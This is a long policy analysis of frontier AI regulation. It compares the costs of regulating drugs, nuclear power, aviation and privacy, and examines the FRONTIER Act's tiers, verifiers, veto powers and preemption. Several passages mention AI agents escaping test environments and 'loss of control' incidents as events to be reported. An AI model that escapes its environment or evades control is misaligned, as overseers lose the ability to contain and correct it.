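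The EU has given both powers to the Commission. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to provide and the deadline. Lutnick's letter cited its legal basis, but Anthropic says it received no details of the danger. The Commission can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. If the documents don't settle whether a developer has complied, the Commission can require access to the model and evaluate it.

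These enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so they reveal more about how the EU intends to treat developers than about how well it can judge a model. Nearly all the leading developers are American, and European politicians responded to the loss of Fable 5 by calling for home-grown alternatives, so the Commission also has commercial and political interests at stake. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, which would help if it can't hire enough of its own, but many of the best candidates work for developers or depend on them for access to models.

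## What regulation has cost in other industries and in AI

Even a fair and competent regulator makes companies spend money on compliance and customers wait longer for products. Regulation of medicines, nuclear power, aviation and online privacy provides evidence of how large these expenses and delays can be. Most studies measure them better than the benefits, since nobody can count the accidents a rule prevented.

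### Medicines

Since 1938 American companies have had to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress passed amendments that also made them prove that it works, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over human trials, and removed the deadline by which the agency had to reject an application. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, made the best-known estimate of what these changes cost. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

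Peltzman estimated how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments by fitting a model to 15 years of earlier data. In the model, the number of new drugs depended mainly on the size of the prescription market. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall from that prediction to the amendments.

He then checked whether the missing drugs would have been useless. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 20% of the drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with about 10% of those from 1964–70. But he estimated that wasted spending had stayed at roughly the same fraction of the new drugs' value. For 1970, he put the value of the missing drugs at $300 million to $400 million and the cost of weaker price competition at $50 million. Those losses far exceeded the savings on ineffective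 drugs, and the net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on all American spending on medicines.

The main weakness is that Peltzman attributed to regulation everything his model couldn't explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes. Researchers might have already made the easiest discoveries. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, might have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required. Better science had also made safety testing more expensive.

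Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as a comparison, because it faced the same scientific and commercial changes but didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They attributed the whole British decline to causes other than regulation and concluded that the American rules had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. By their estimate, the rules accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

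The comparison is imperfect because Britain tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the true effect of the US amendments may have been larger. Even so, the study makes it likely that regulation caused some but not all of the decline. Drug research has continued to become less productive since then, and *Innovation crisis in the pharmaceutical industry* (Laermann-Nguyen and Backfisch, 2021), a survey of the literature, concludes that the later causes seem to be largely technological.

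Neither estimate of the 1962 amendments measures what a safety check is worth. Peltzman left drug safety to a separate study, which found that accounting for unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the net cost larger. More importantly, both studies compare one approval regime with a stricter one. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law. The studies therefore offer little support for having no approval requirement at all, because they examine what happened when Congress added a second one.

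In 1992 Congress made the opposite change, letting the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimated that the faster access was worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. However, the gains are economic benefits converted into life-years, not a count of patients who lived longer. The losses are also hard to count, because a death caused by a drug such as the painkiller Vioxx can look like an ordinary heart attack.

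Some delays bring almost no safety benefit. In 2015 the FDA took a median of 42 months to approve a generic drug, a copy of a medicine that patients had already used for years. In *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper that was not peer reviewed, Mulligan (2021) reports that monthly approvals of generics rose from 54 to 73 after the agency changed its priorities in 2017, while inflation-adjusted drug prices fell by 1.5% over two years. The faster approvals may not have caused that fall, because other things changed too and prices fell faster in the following two years, when approvals slowed.

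Mulligan's account also suggests that a bigger budget won't necessarily speed up an agency. Approval times for generics rose after 2012, even though Congress had let the FDA charge fees for reviewing them. He adds that patients waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unapproved ones that are useless or dangerous. In AI, customers who can't use a delayed American model might turn to a foreign one with weaker safeguards.

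### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that safety rules made unaffordable. American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, while regulators kept adding requirements, especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Some utilities had to rebuild parts of half-finished plants.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) used five decades of data to break down construction costs by component. They found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers, which have little to do with the reactor hardware, accounted for more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers' productivity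 was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry expected.

This method can't fully separate the effects of regulation from those of management. A utility may hire more supervisors because its site is badly organized or because inspectors demand more documents, and both are counted as supervision costs. The study therefore refutes the claim that safety rules explain everything, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for their share.

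The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of about $14 billion, and started operating roughly seven years late. The builders began before they had finished the detailed design, some prefabricated parts arrived with defects, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The regulator was demanding, but it had approved the basic design before full construction began.

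South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet its reported costs fell as the same companies repeatedly built similar plants. Those figures come from the industry, and a scandal over forged safety certificates in 2012 and 2013 suggests that some of the savings may have come from skimping on safety. Still, Korea's experience suggests that stable rules and repeated designs can keep costs down even where each plant needs a licence.

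Besides raising electricity bills, expensive reactors led some utilities to burn coal instead, and the resulting air pollution killed people. Accounts of nuclear safety did not include these deaths.

### Aviation

Aviation is the most encouraging comparison. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculate in *Airline Safety* (2024) that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Flying became an everyday form of transport over the same period, so strict safety rules evidently didn't stop the industry from growing.

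It is much harder to show that certification, the process by which a regulator approves an aircraft design, caused the improvement. Engines, radar, pilot training and air traffic control all got better, and investigators published what they learned from each crash. No large country let airlines fly uncertified airliners, so there is nothing to compare certified ones with. Even without a law, manufacturers would have tried to avoid crashes, because passengers risk their own lives and can refuse to board.

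The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that certifying a new aircraft type also takes a long time, typically five to nine years. An airliner may stay in service for decades, so its manufacturer can make up for the delay, but a frontier model held back for five years would be obsolete by the time it was released.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing added software to the MAX that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The company made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

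Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as nearly identical to older 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

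The FAA was already delegating before the MAX, and most of the fall in accident rates happened while it did so. The MAX is therefore strong evidence against delegating when the regulator can't check the result, but only weak evidence against delegation in general. AI developers that test their own models have the same conflict of interest, and officials have less experience to draw on in catching their mistakes. The MAX also shows that the risk of large financial losses doesn't always prevent a disaster. Boeing estimated that the grounding cost it around $20 billion, but nothing had led it to expect those costs when it designed the software.

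### Privacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is closer to AI regulation in that it applies to software that companies update constantly. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by about a third in the long run.

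That last figure depends on a difficult assumption about apps that nobody built. Janssen and colleagues reasoned that fewer attempts would also mean fewer hits, because it is often impossible to predict which apps will succeed. The study also has no good comparison group, because most apps in the store were available to Europeans, so some of the departures could have had other causes, such as changes in how Google ran the store.

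*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the companies that supply them with advertising, analytics and similar tools. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the advantage of Google and Facebook. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

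Critics of regulation can cite the first result, and defenders can cite the second. The rebound may have happened because websites learned how to comply, or because they noticed that regulators were issuing few fines. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by how many websites used each supplier, rather than by each supplier's revenue.

Neither study measures most of what the law was meant to achieve. A fall in the number of suppliers a website uses is partly a benefit, because fewer companies receive its visitors' data. Guy Aridor and colleagues found that about one in eight visitors to online travel sites used the new right to avoid tracking, so some people evidently valued it. Nobody has convincingly estimated the monetary value of that benefit. The GDPR also covers companies of almost every size, whereas the main duties in the American frontier laws fall on a few very large developers,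 so those laws are unlikely to make small companies leave in large numbers.

### Estimates for AI laws

The European Commission's assessment of its 2021 proposal for an AI Act estimated that compliance for a typical high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is between 5% and 9% of the cost of the system itself, which is about €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, calculated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years.

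Researchers who worked on the study supporting the Commission's assessment replied that the larger figure applied the costs of high-risk systems too widely and was calculated as if companies took none of the required precautions already. The Commission's figure has the opposite weakness, since it describes an average system and leaves out much of the cost of setting up quality controls for the first time.

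Neither estimate covers frontier developers. The 2021 proposal contained no special duties for general-purpose models, so the official assessment did not include the cost of such duties. Legislators added them later, during the negotiations.

American estimates have a similar problem. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. Crenshaw also uses it to argue against regulation in other states. But Colorado replaced the law before its main duties took effect, so nobody can check the projection. The law would also have affected thousands of ordinary employers, whereas SB 53 affects a handful of AI companies.

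Legislative analyses of the state frontier laws mostly estimate what the state will spend, rather than what developers will. In the earlier examples, compliance was assumed to cost $20 million a year, enough to pay 50 people $400,000 each to write frameworks, prepare reports and assist auditors, while a one-month release delay cost the developer $250 million. A law that only required documents would therefore be cheap for a large developer, but one that regularly delayed releases could cost more than ten times as much.

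### Late arrivals in Europe

Europeans have had to wait for several AI products, and critics often blame "EU regulation" in general. The causes differ:

| Product | Launch in the US | Launch in the EU | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law, including a dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
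| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed EU competition rules; several European languages were also not ready |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no particular law |

All four products had reached Europe before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The companies may have held some products back while they studied the coming law, but privacy and competition rules explain the documented disputes much better than the Act does. Sora was also late to reach Britain, which has no AI Act.

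The delays kept Europeans from using the tools for two to eighteen months and left European businesses less time to learn how to work with them. In return, Europeans got some protection for their personal data. Whether that was a good exchange has little to do with catastrophic risk, because none of the delays gave officials time to test for it.

The list also depends on the reasons companies chose to give. A developer that isn't ready to launch, or wants to pressure legislators, can blame a law without publishing any evidence. Not all of Apple's delay can be attributed to competition rules, since it needed time to add languages regardless.

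### The $600 billion estimate

The largest figure in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, among others, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The total has two parts:

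- **Cheaper services, $39 billion.** The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. CCIA assumes that AI makes its users 15% more productive and that national rules would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 3%, which it assumes contractors would pass on in full.
- **Higher tax revenue, $561 billion.** CCIA takes a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It then counts 17.3% of the extra income in each year as federal revenue.

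The second step credits preemption with the whole economic gain from AI. That is right only if AI would add nothing to the American economy before 2036 unless Congress overrode the states. CCIA says only that "most" of the benefits would come later without preemption. If state laws would have reduced AI's contribution by 5%, preemption would bring in about $28 billion in extra revenue over ten years.

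Penn Wharton's researchers estimate that AI as a whole could reduce deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication. They drew no connection to preemption and warned that such budget projections are premature. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* gives a similar figure of about $435 billion by 2035. CCIA therefore claims a larger benefit from preemption alone than Penn Wharton, the group it relies on, estimates for AI as a whole.

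CCIA may not be too optimistic about AI itself. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a Yale Budget Lab scenario in which rapid growth from AI would add $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030 alone, compared with the $47 billion CCIA expects that year. But Yale's slow-growth scenario shows little change. The uncertainty about AI far exceeds any plausible effect of state laws.

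The estimate also rose a great deal in six months. CCIA's earlier *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, put the saving at up to $269 billion. Most of the increase came from letting AI's economic gains build up from year to year, which the first version hadn't done. Neither version compared states that had passed AI laws with states that hadn't.

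CCIA is right that conflicting rules can be wasteful. It counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and a company that operates nationally has to find out which apply to it. But most of those laws don't concern the training of frontier models, and the three state frontier laws are deliberately alike. The estimate may also describe a bill Congress is no longer considering. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

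### How far the comparisons apply

Frontier AI has something in common with each of these industries, but it combines their features in an unusual way:

| Industry | Few companies | Rare, very large harms | New products within months | Accepted safety tests | Long accident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | No | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with few severe accidents |
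| Large airliners | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apps and websites | No | No | Yes | Few | Partly |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Feared, not yet seen | Yes | No | No |

Because there are few frontier developers, a regulator could get to know each of them well, as the FAA knows Boeing. This makes supervision cheaper than it is for apps, but it also makes the regulator more dependent on the companies' engineers. Nuclear power and aviation are better guides than privacy to the possible benefits of regulation, because frontier AI could also cause rare, very large harms. Apps are a better guide to the effects of delay, since a few months is a long time in the life of a model.

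The drug studies are the best evidence that an approval requirement can greatly reduce the number of new products. However, Peltzman and Grabowski studied a rule that made companies prove their products worked, and nobody proposes that AI developers prove their models are useful. A catastrophic-risk test would be closer to the 1938 safety requirement, and these studies didn't measure that requirement's effect on the number of new drugs. A patient may also have no substitute for a missing drug, whereas most customers waiting for a delayed model can use the previous one.

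The lack of accepted tests is the most serious difference. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much load a wing must bear and then bend one until it breaks. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for the risk of losing control of an AI system. An AI regulator would therefore have to change its requirements as the science improved, and similar changes helped make American reactors expensive. Exempting models already in training from new requirements would avoid some of the cost but would leave newly discovered dangers in those models.

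The short accident record makes the benefits of regulating AI hard to measure, even after a law takes effect. Regulators could learn little from a decade without a catastrophe, because the rules might have worked or might have been unnecessary. They would have to rely on counts of more frequent events, such as agents escaping from test environments, and those counts could rise simply because companies were looking harder for them.

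The costs should be easier to study, but the state laws won't provide a natural comparison like the one between Britain and the United States. The same few developers must obey the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and they release the same models everywhere. Researchers would need the companies' records of how long each review took, what it cost and whether it changed a release date. None of the three state laws requires developers to publish them.

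## How much constraint, and on what

Suppose a law requires an outside review before a developer releases a new model, and the review delays the release by a month and a half. The model would bring society $2 billion of benefit a month, so the delay costs $3 billion. The reviewers would catch 60% of flaws that would cause a $2 trillion catastrophe. Both the model's value and the potential harm are larger here than in the earlier examples. If the model has such a flaw, the review avoids $1.2 trillion of harm on average, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the chance of a flaw is above 0.25% (3 ÷ 1,200).

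| Chance of a catastrophic flaw | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | Loss of $1.8 billion |
| 0.25% | $3 billion | $3 billion | Break-even |
| 0.5% | $6 billion | $3 billion | Gain of $3 billion |

If two people agree about everything else, the one who puts the chance at 1 in 200 should want the review and the one who puts it at 1 in 1,000 should oppose it. Both are being reasonable, since nobody can yet measure that chance precisely.

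The calculation also assumes that every undetected flaw leads to the disaster. If only one in ten did, the break-even chance would rise to 2.5%. False alarms are left out too. If reviewers wrongly held back 5% of safe models for another six months, that would add about $600 million to the average cost and raise the break-even chance to 0.3%. But customers can usually keep using the previous model during a delay. If that gave them two thirds of the benefit, the delay would cost only $1 billion and the break-even chance would fall to about 0.08%. If customers switched to a rival's unreviewed model, the review might prevent very little harm.

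Legislators can influence the cost of looking for a flaw, though they can't do much about the true chance that one exists. If reviewers started during training and needed only two weeks at the end, the delay would cost about $1 billion. The person who put the chance at 0.1% would then also gain from the review. Shortening a review may settle more disputes than arguing about the probability of disaster.

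### Two economic models of caution

The calculation treats a disaster as a large bill. Two economic models examine what changes when people can't undo the harm.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove dangerous. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one, but nobody knows at the start whether it will cause a disaster. If it does, industries that use it suffer damage in proportion to its productivity, and some can't go back to the old technology. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous.

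Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 50% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. After one year without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 11%, and after two, to about 6%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage it causes. A uniform rule for every industry helps, but it generally can't produce the best result, because the danger differs from one use to another.

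Their most surprising result is that faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large. An industry that uses the technology this year gets this year's gain. But if it then can't stop using the technology, it suffers damage in every later year, and that damage grows with the technology's productivity.

The model supports staged releases, and stricter limits on using AI to design pathogens than to draft emails. It fits frontier AI less well in three ways. Developers replace their AI models every few months, so a year without incidents from one is weaker evidence about the next. A developer can lose control of a system that no industry has adopted. And if people discover dangers mainly by using a technology, slowing its adoption also delays those discoveries.

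Charles Jones studies a starker choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use it for as long as it likes, then stop and keep the gains. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6% (a 1% chance of losing six times a year's consumption), so society should continue. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less relative to staying alive. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the expected loss are then equal.

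How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value:

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| Half the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| A quarter of the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The odds and the growth rate are the same in every row, so two people can agree about what AI will do and still disagree about whether to stop it after two years or after forty. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Someone with 40 years left who could gain another 40, and who cared only about how long they lived, would accept any risk below 50%.

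Jones's 10% and 1% are illustrations, so the table can't be used to set a stopping date. Someone who also cared about future generations would stop sooner. The simple model also leaves out the main purpose of safety rules, which is to lower the annual risk while people keep using AI. If a rule cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% at little cost, society could use the technology for longer and be safer each year.

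### Which developers and models to cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that has to make most of these choices. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below it:

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
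| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | The same, with $5 billion and $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still unreleased. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new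 Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Training compute is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, so the company and the government know early whether the law applies. It also roughly tracks the cost of training, so a threshold exempts most universities and small companies. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a fixed threshold misses models that become capable with less computation. A developer can also make a small model more capable by training it on a large one's answers, or improve a model by letting it do more computation while it answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

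Cheaper computing has the opposite effect, because it carries more ordinary models over a fixed threshold. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to raise the threshold over time, which keeps the law focused on the few most advanced models, or lower it, which keeps the law focused on a given level of danger. The FRONTIER Act is meant to cover whatever presents catastrophic risk, but it would let officials raise the threshold and not lower it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute post that broadly welcomes the bill, calls for letting officials lower it. Letting them move it in either direction, with published reasons, would best fit the bill's aim.

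A capability test targets the danger more directly. The law would apply, for example, to any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it, and that person usually works for the developer. One earlier bill combined the two approaches. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), it covered models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and were either broadly capable or designed for fields such as biology or cyber operations. The second condition would have excluded few models, since nearly all models of that size are broadly capable, and the compute threshold would still have excluded a small model built for biology.

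Other duties are better assigned to companies than to models. Protecting weights, monitoring agents and deciding who can halt a training run are tasks for a whole organization, and they continue from one release to the next. A company's revenue and spending are also easy to check. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the FRONTIER Act for covering even developers with no revenue, whom the June draft had exempted. But it covers them only in its lowest tier. To count as large, a company had to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would need neither a safety framework nor an auditor.

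The three criteria work best in combination. Compute can serve as a simple way to determine who has to run tests, the results can be used to determine which models need stricter safeguards, and company size can be used to determine who must pay for permanent auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duties depend on compute and size but very little on test results. A small developer whose model showed a dangerous ability would take on no extra duties unless the government issued an emergency order.

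### Precise rules or a general standard

A precise rule specifies exactly what a company must do, so an official can check whether it did. A general standard, such as the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, can cover unforeseen dangers but leaves the company unsure what it must do and gives officials more discretion. The FRONTIER Act combines a precise 72-hour reporting deadline with a very broad standard for verifiers. They must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

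This test resembles the calculation for the six-week review, but it compares a model's total benefit with its total expected harm, not the benefit of one more precaution with its cost. A model that brings $24 billion of benefit a year would pass with a 1% annual chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, because the expected harm is only $20 billion a year. If the developer could remove nearly all of that danger for $1 billion, the precaution would clearly be worth taking, but the test wouldn't require it. A better standard would also require any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

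A rule that looks precise can still be unclear if it leaves a key term undefined. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report theft of a model's weights and any "loss of control" of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt, so it covers far more than the three state laws do. But it doesn't define loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the phrase as including every escape from a test environment, which would cover many of the roughly 80 cases OpenAI reported to California, but a developer's lawyers might read it much more narrowly. The Institute for Security + Technology cites cybersecurity as a warning, because the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a reporting law in 2022.

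Precise rules suit acts that people already understand, such as copying weights without permission or entering another company's network. A law could list these and add a general duty to report anything similarly serious. The list would give officials clear rules to enforce from the first day, and the general duty would cover new kinds of failure.

Officials also need to be able to investigate what companies report. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for granting no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents after an incident. This criticism is right for smaller developers but slightly overstated for the largest ones, since a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment of them and see the unredacted results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that whistleblowers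 have no way to report violations of the new rules. The incident-reporting channel would accept confidential reports from the public, but the bill wouldn't stop a company from firing an employee who used it.

### Testing at release or throughout the year

Release is a natural time to test a model because the model is nearly finished and the developer, who wants to launch it, has a strong reason to cooperate. But a test at release comes too late to prevent harm that begins inside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face did, and every extra day of testing delays the product.

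The FRONTIER Act relies on continuous assessment instead. A verifier would have access to a very large developer's staff, records and systems, and would examine internal use as well as products. It would have to report at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable judgement no longer held. Developers would not have to wait for the verifier before a release.

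This causes little delay, but a company that launched a model every two months could release three between regular reports. The bill partly addresses this problem by letting the verifier report more often and the Under Secretary order extra assessments. It would be safer to combine continuous access with a short check before each major release. Verifiers who already knew the company and its earlier models would have to examine only what had changed, so a two-week review would be much more realistic for them than for an outsider.

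The government could also do this work itself. The Institute for Security + Technology notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, public assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But they would need money. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years. The FRONTIER Act provides no funding for its new office.

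### Advice or a veto

If evaluators have no veto, a developer can release a model the day after an evaluator publishes an alarming report about it. A veto would let evaluators block that release, but a mistaken evaluator could also keep a safe and useful product off the market.

Even a fairly good test would make this mistake often. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a catastrophic flaw, and a test catches 60% of flawed models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 models, the test would flag 60 dangerous ones and 4,995 safe ones, so only about 1.2% of the flagged models would be dangerous. An alarm could still justify a delay. If every flaw led to a $2 trillion disaster, the expected loss from releasing a flagged model would be about $24 billion, while holding it for six months would cost $12 billion. If only one flaw in ten led to the disaster, the expected loss would be about $2.4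 billion, enough to justify a hold of one month but not of six. An alarm is therefore a good reason for a short pause and a more careful test, but a much weaker reason for a long ban.

OpenAI's proposal gives the government no veto, and Anthropic's would let the government block only deployment. The FRONTIER Act gives its private verifiers no veto. A developer would have 14 days to tell its verifier how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the Under Secretary would receive the verifier's opinion of the plan. The bill doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives verifiers a reason to recommend too much, much as drug officials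 have a reason to delay.

The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition requires only that the risk, not the disaster, be present or impending, and a risk can be present for years without a disaster being close. Many capable models might meet that test, so the use of this power would depend heavily on how a particular secretary interpreted it.

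A developer that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day, or about $300 million a month. If it kept a quarter of the model's $2 billion monthly benefit, it would earn $500 million a month. Fines alone might therefore not deter it, but the threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations probably would.

### Rules that expire and rules that tighten

The June draft would have ended its transparency and auditing duties, and its ban on state laws about how developers build models, after three years unless legislators renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has no such "sunset" clause, so its duties and its limits on the states would be permanent.

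A sunset clause makes legislators reconsider a rule they wrote with little knowledge. Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives this some support, because years without serious harm are evidence that a technology is safer than people feared. But a sunset clause also lets a rule's opponents end it by doing nothing. A divided Congress could let incident reporting lapse just as the reports were becoming useful, and companies would have less reason to build good reporting systems if the duty might soon expire.

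The opposite design is a ratchet, in which duties become stricter as models become more capable. For example, a model that passes one published danger threshold might need an outside test, and one that passes the next might be held briefly before release. Officials would have rules ready before a crisis, and developers could anticipate them. But stricter duties triggered by a flawed test are hard to reverse, and agencies rarely give up powers willingly.

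It makes sense for more restrictive rules to expire sooner. Reporting duties place little burden on developers and produce evidence, so they can be permanent. A power to halt models does more damage when officials misuse it, so it should lapse quickly unless they justify it again. The FRONTIER Act applies this kind of time limit to individual orders, but not to the power to issue them.

### A federal floor or a ceiling

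The bill's preemption of state law has divided people more than any other part of it. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws that would be preempted. States could still enforce general law, such as negligence, and regulate how people use AI.

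The revision that Trahan summarized in November would make federal law a floor instead. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Doing so would be easy enough in a Democratic House, but the bill would then lose the Republican most likely to secure both his party's votes and the president's signature.

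The argument for a ceiling is mostly about consistency. Representative Erin Houchin warned that a patchwork of 50 state laws could make the United States fall behind China. On a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA president Matt Schruers said that states might define AI products differently and that smaller businesses would suffer most. He pointed to online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it.

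That kind of conflict is a problem, but frontier developers are among the companies best able to cope with rules that differ between states. If ten states each added $5 million a year to the compliance costs of a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the total would be $50 million, or 0.25% of that revenue. Small businesses would pay nothing if the state laws kept their size thresholds.

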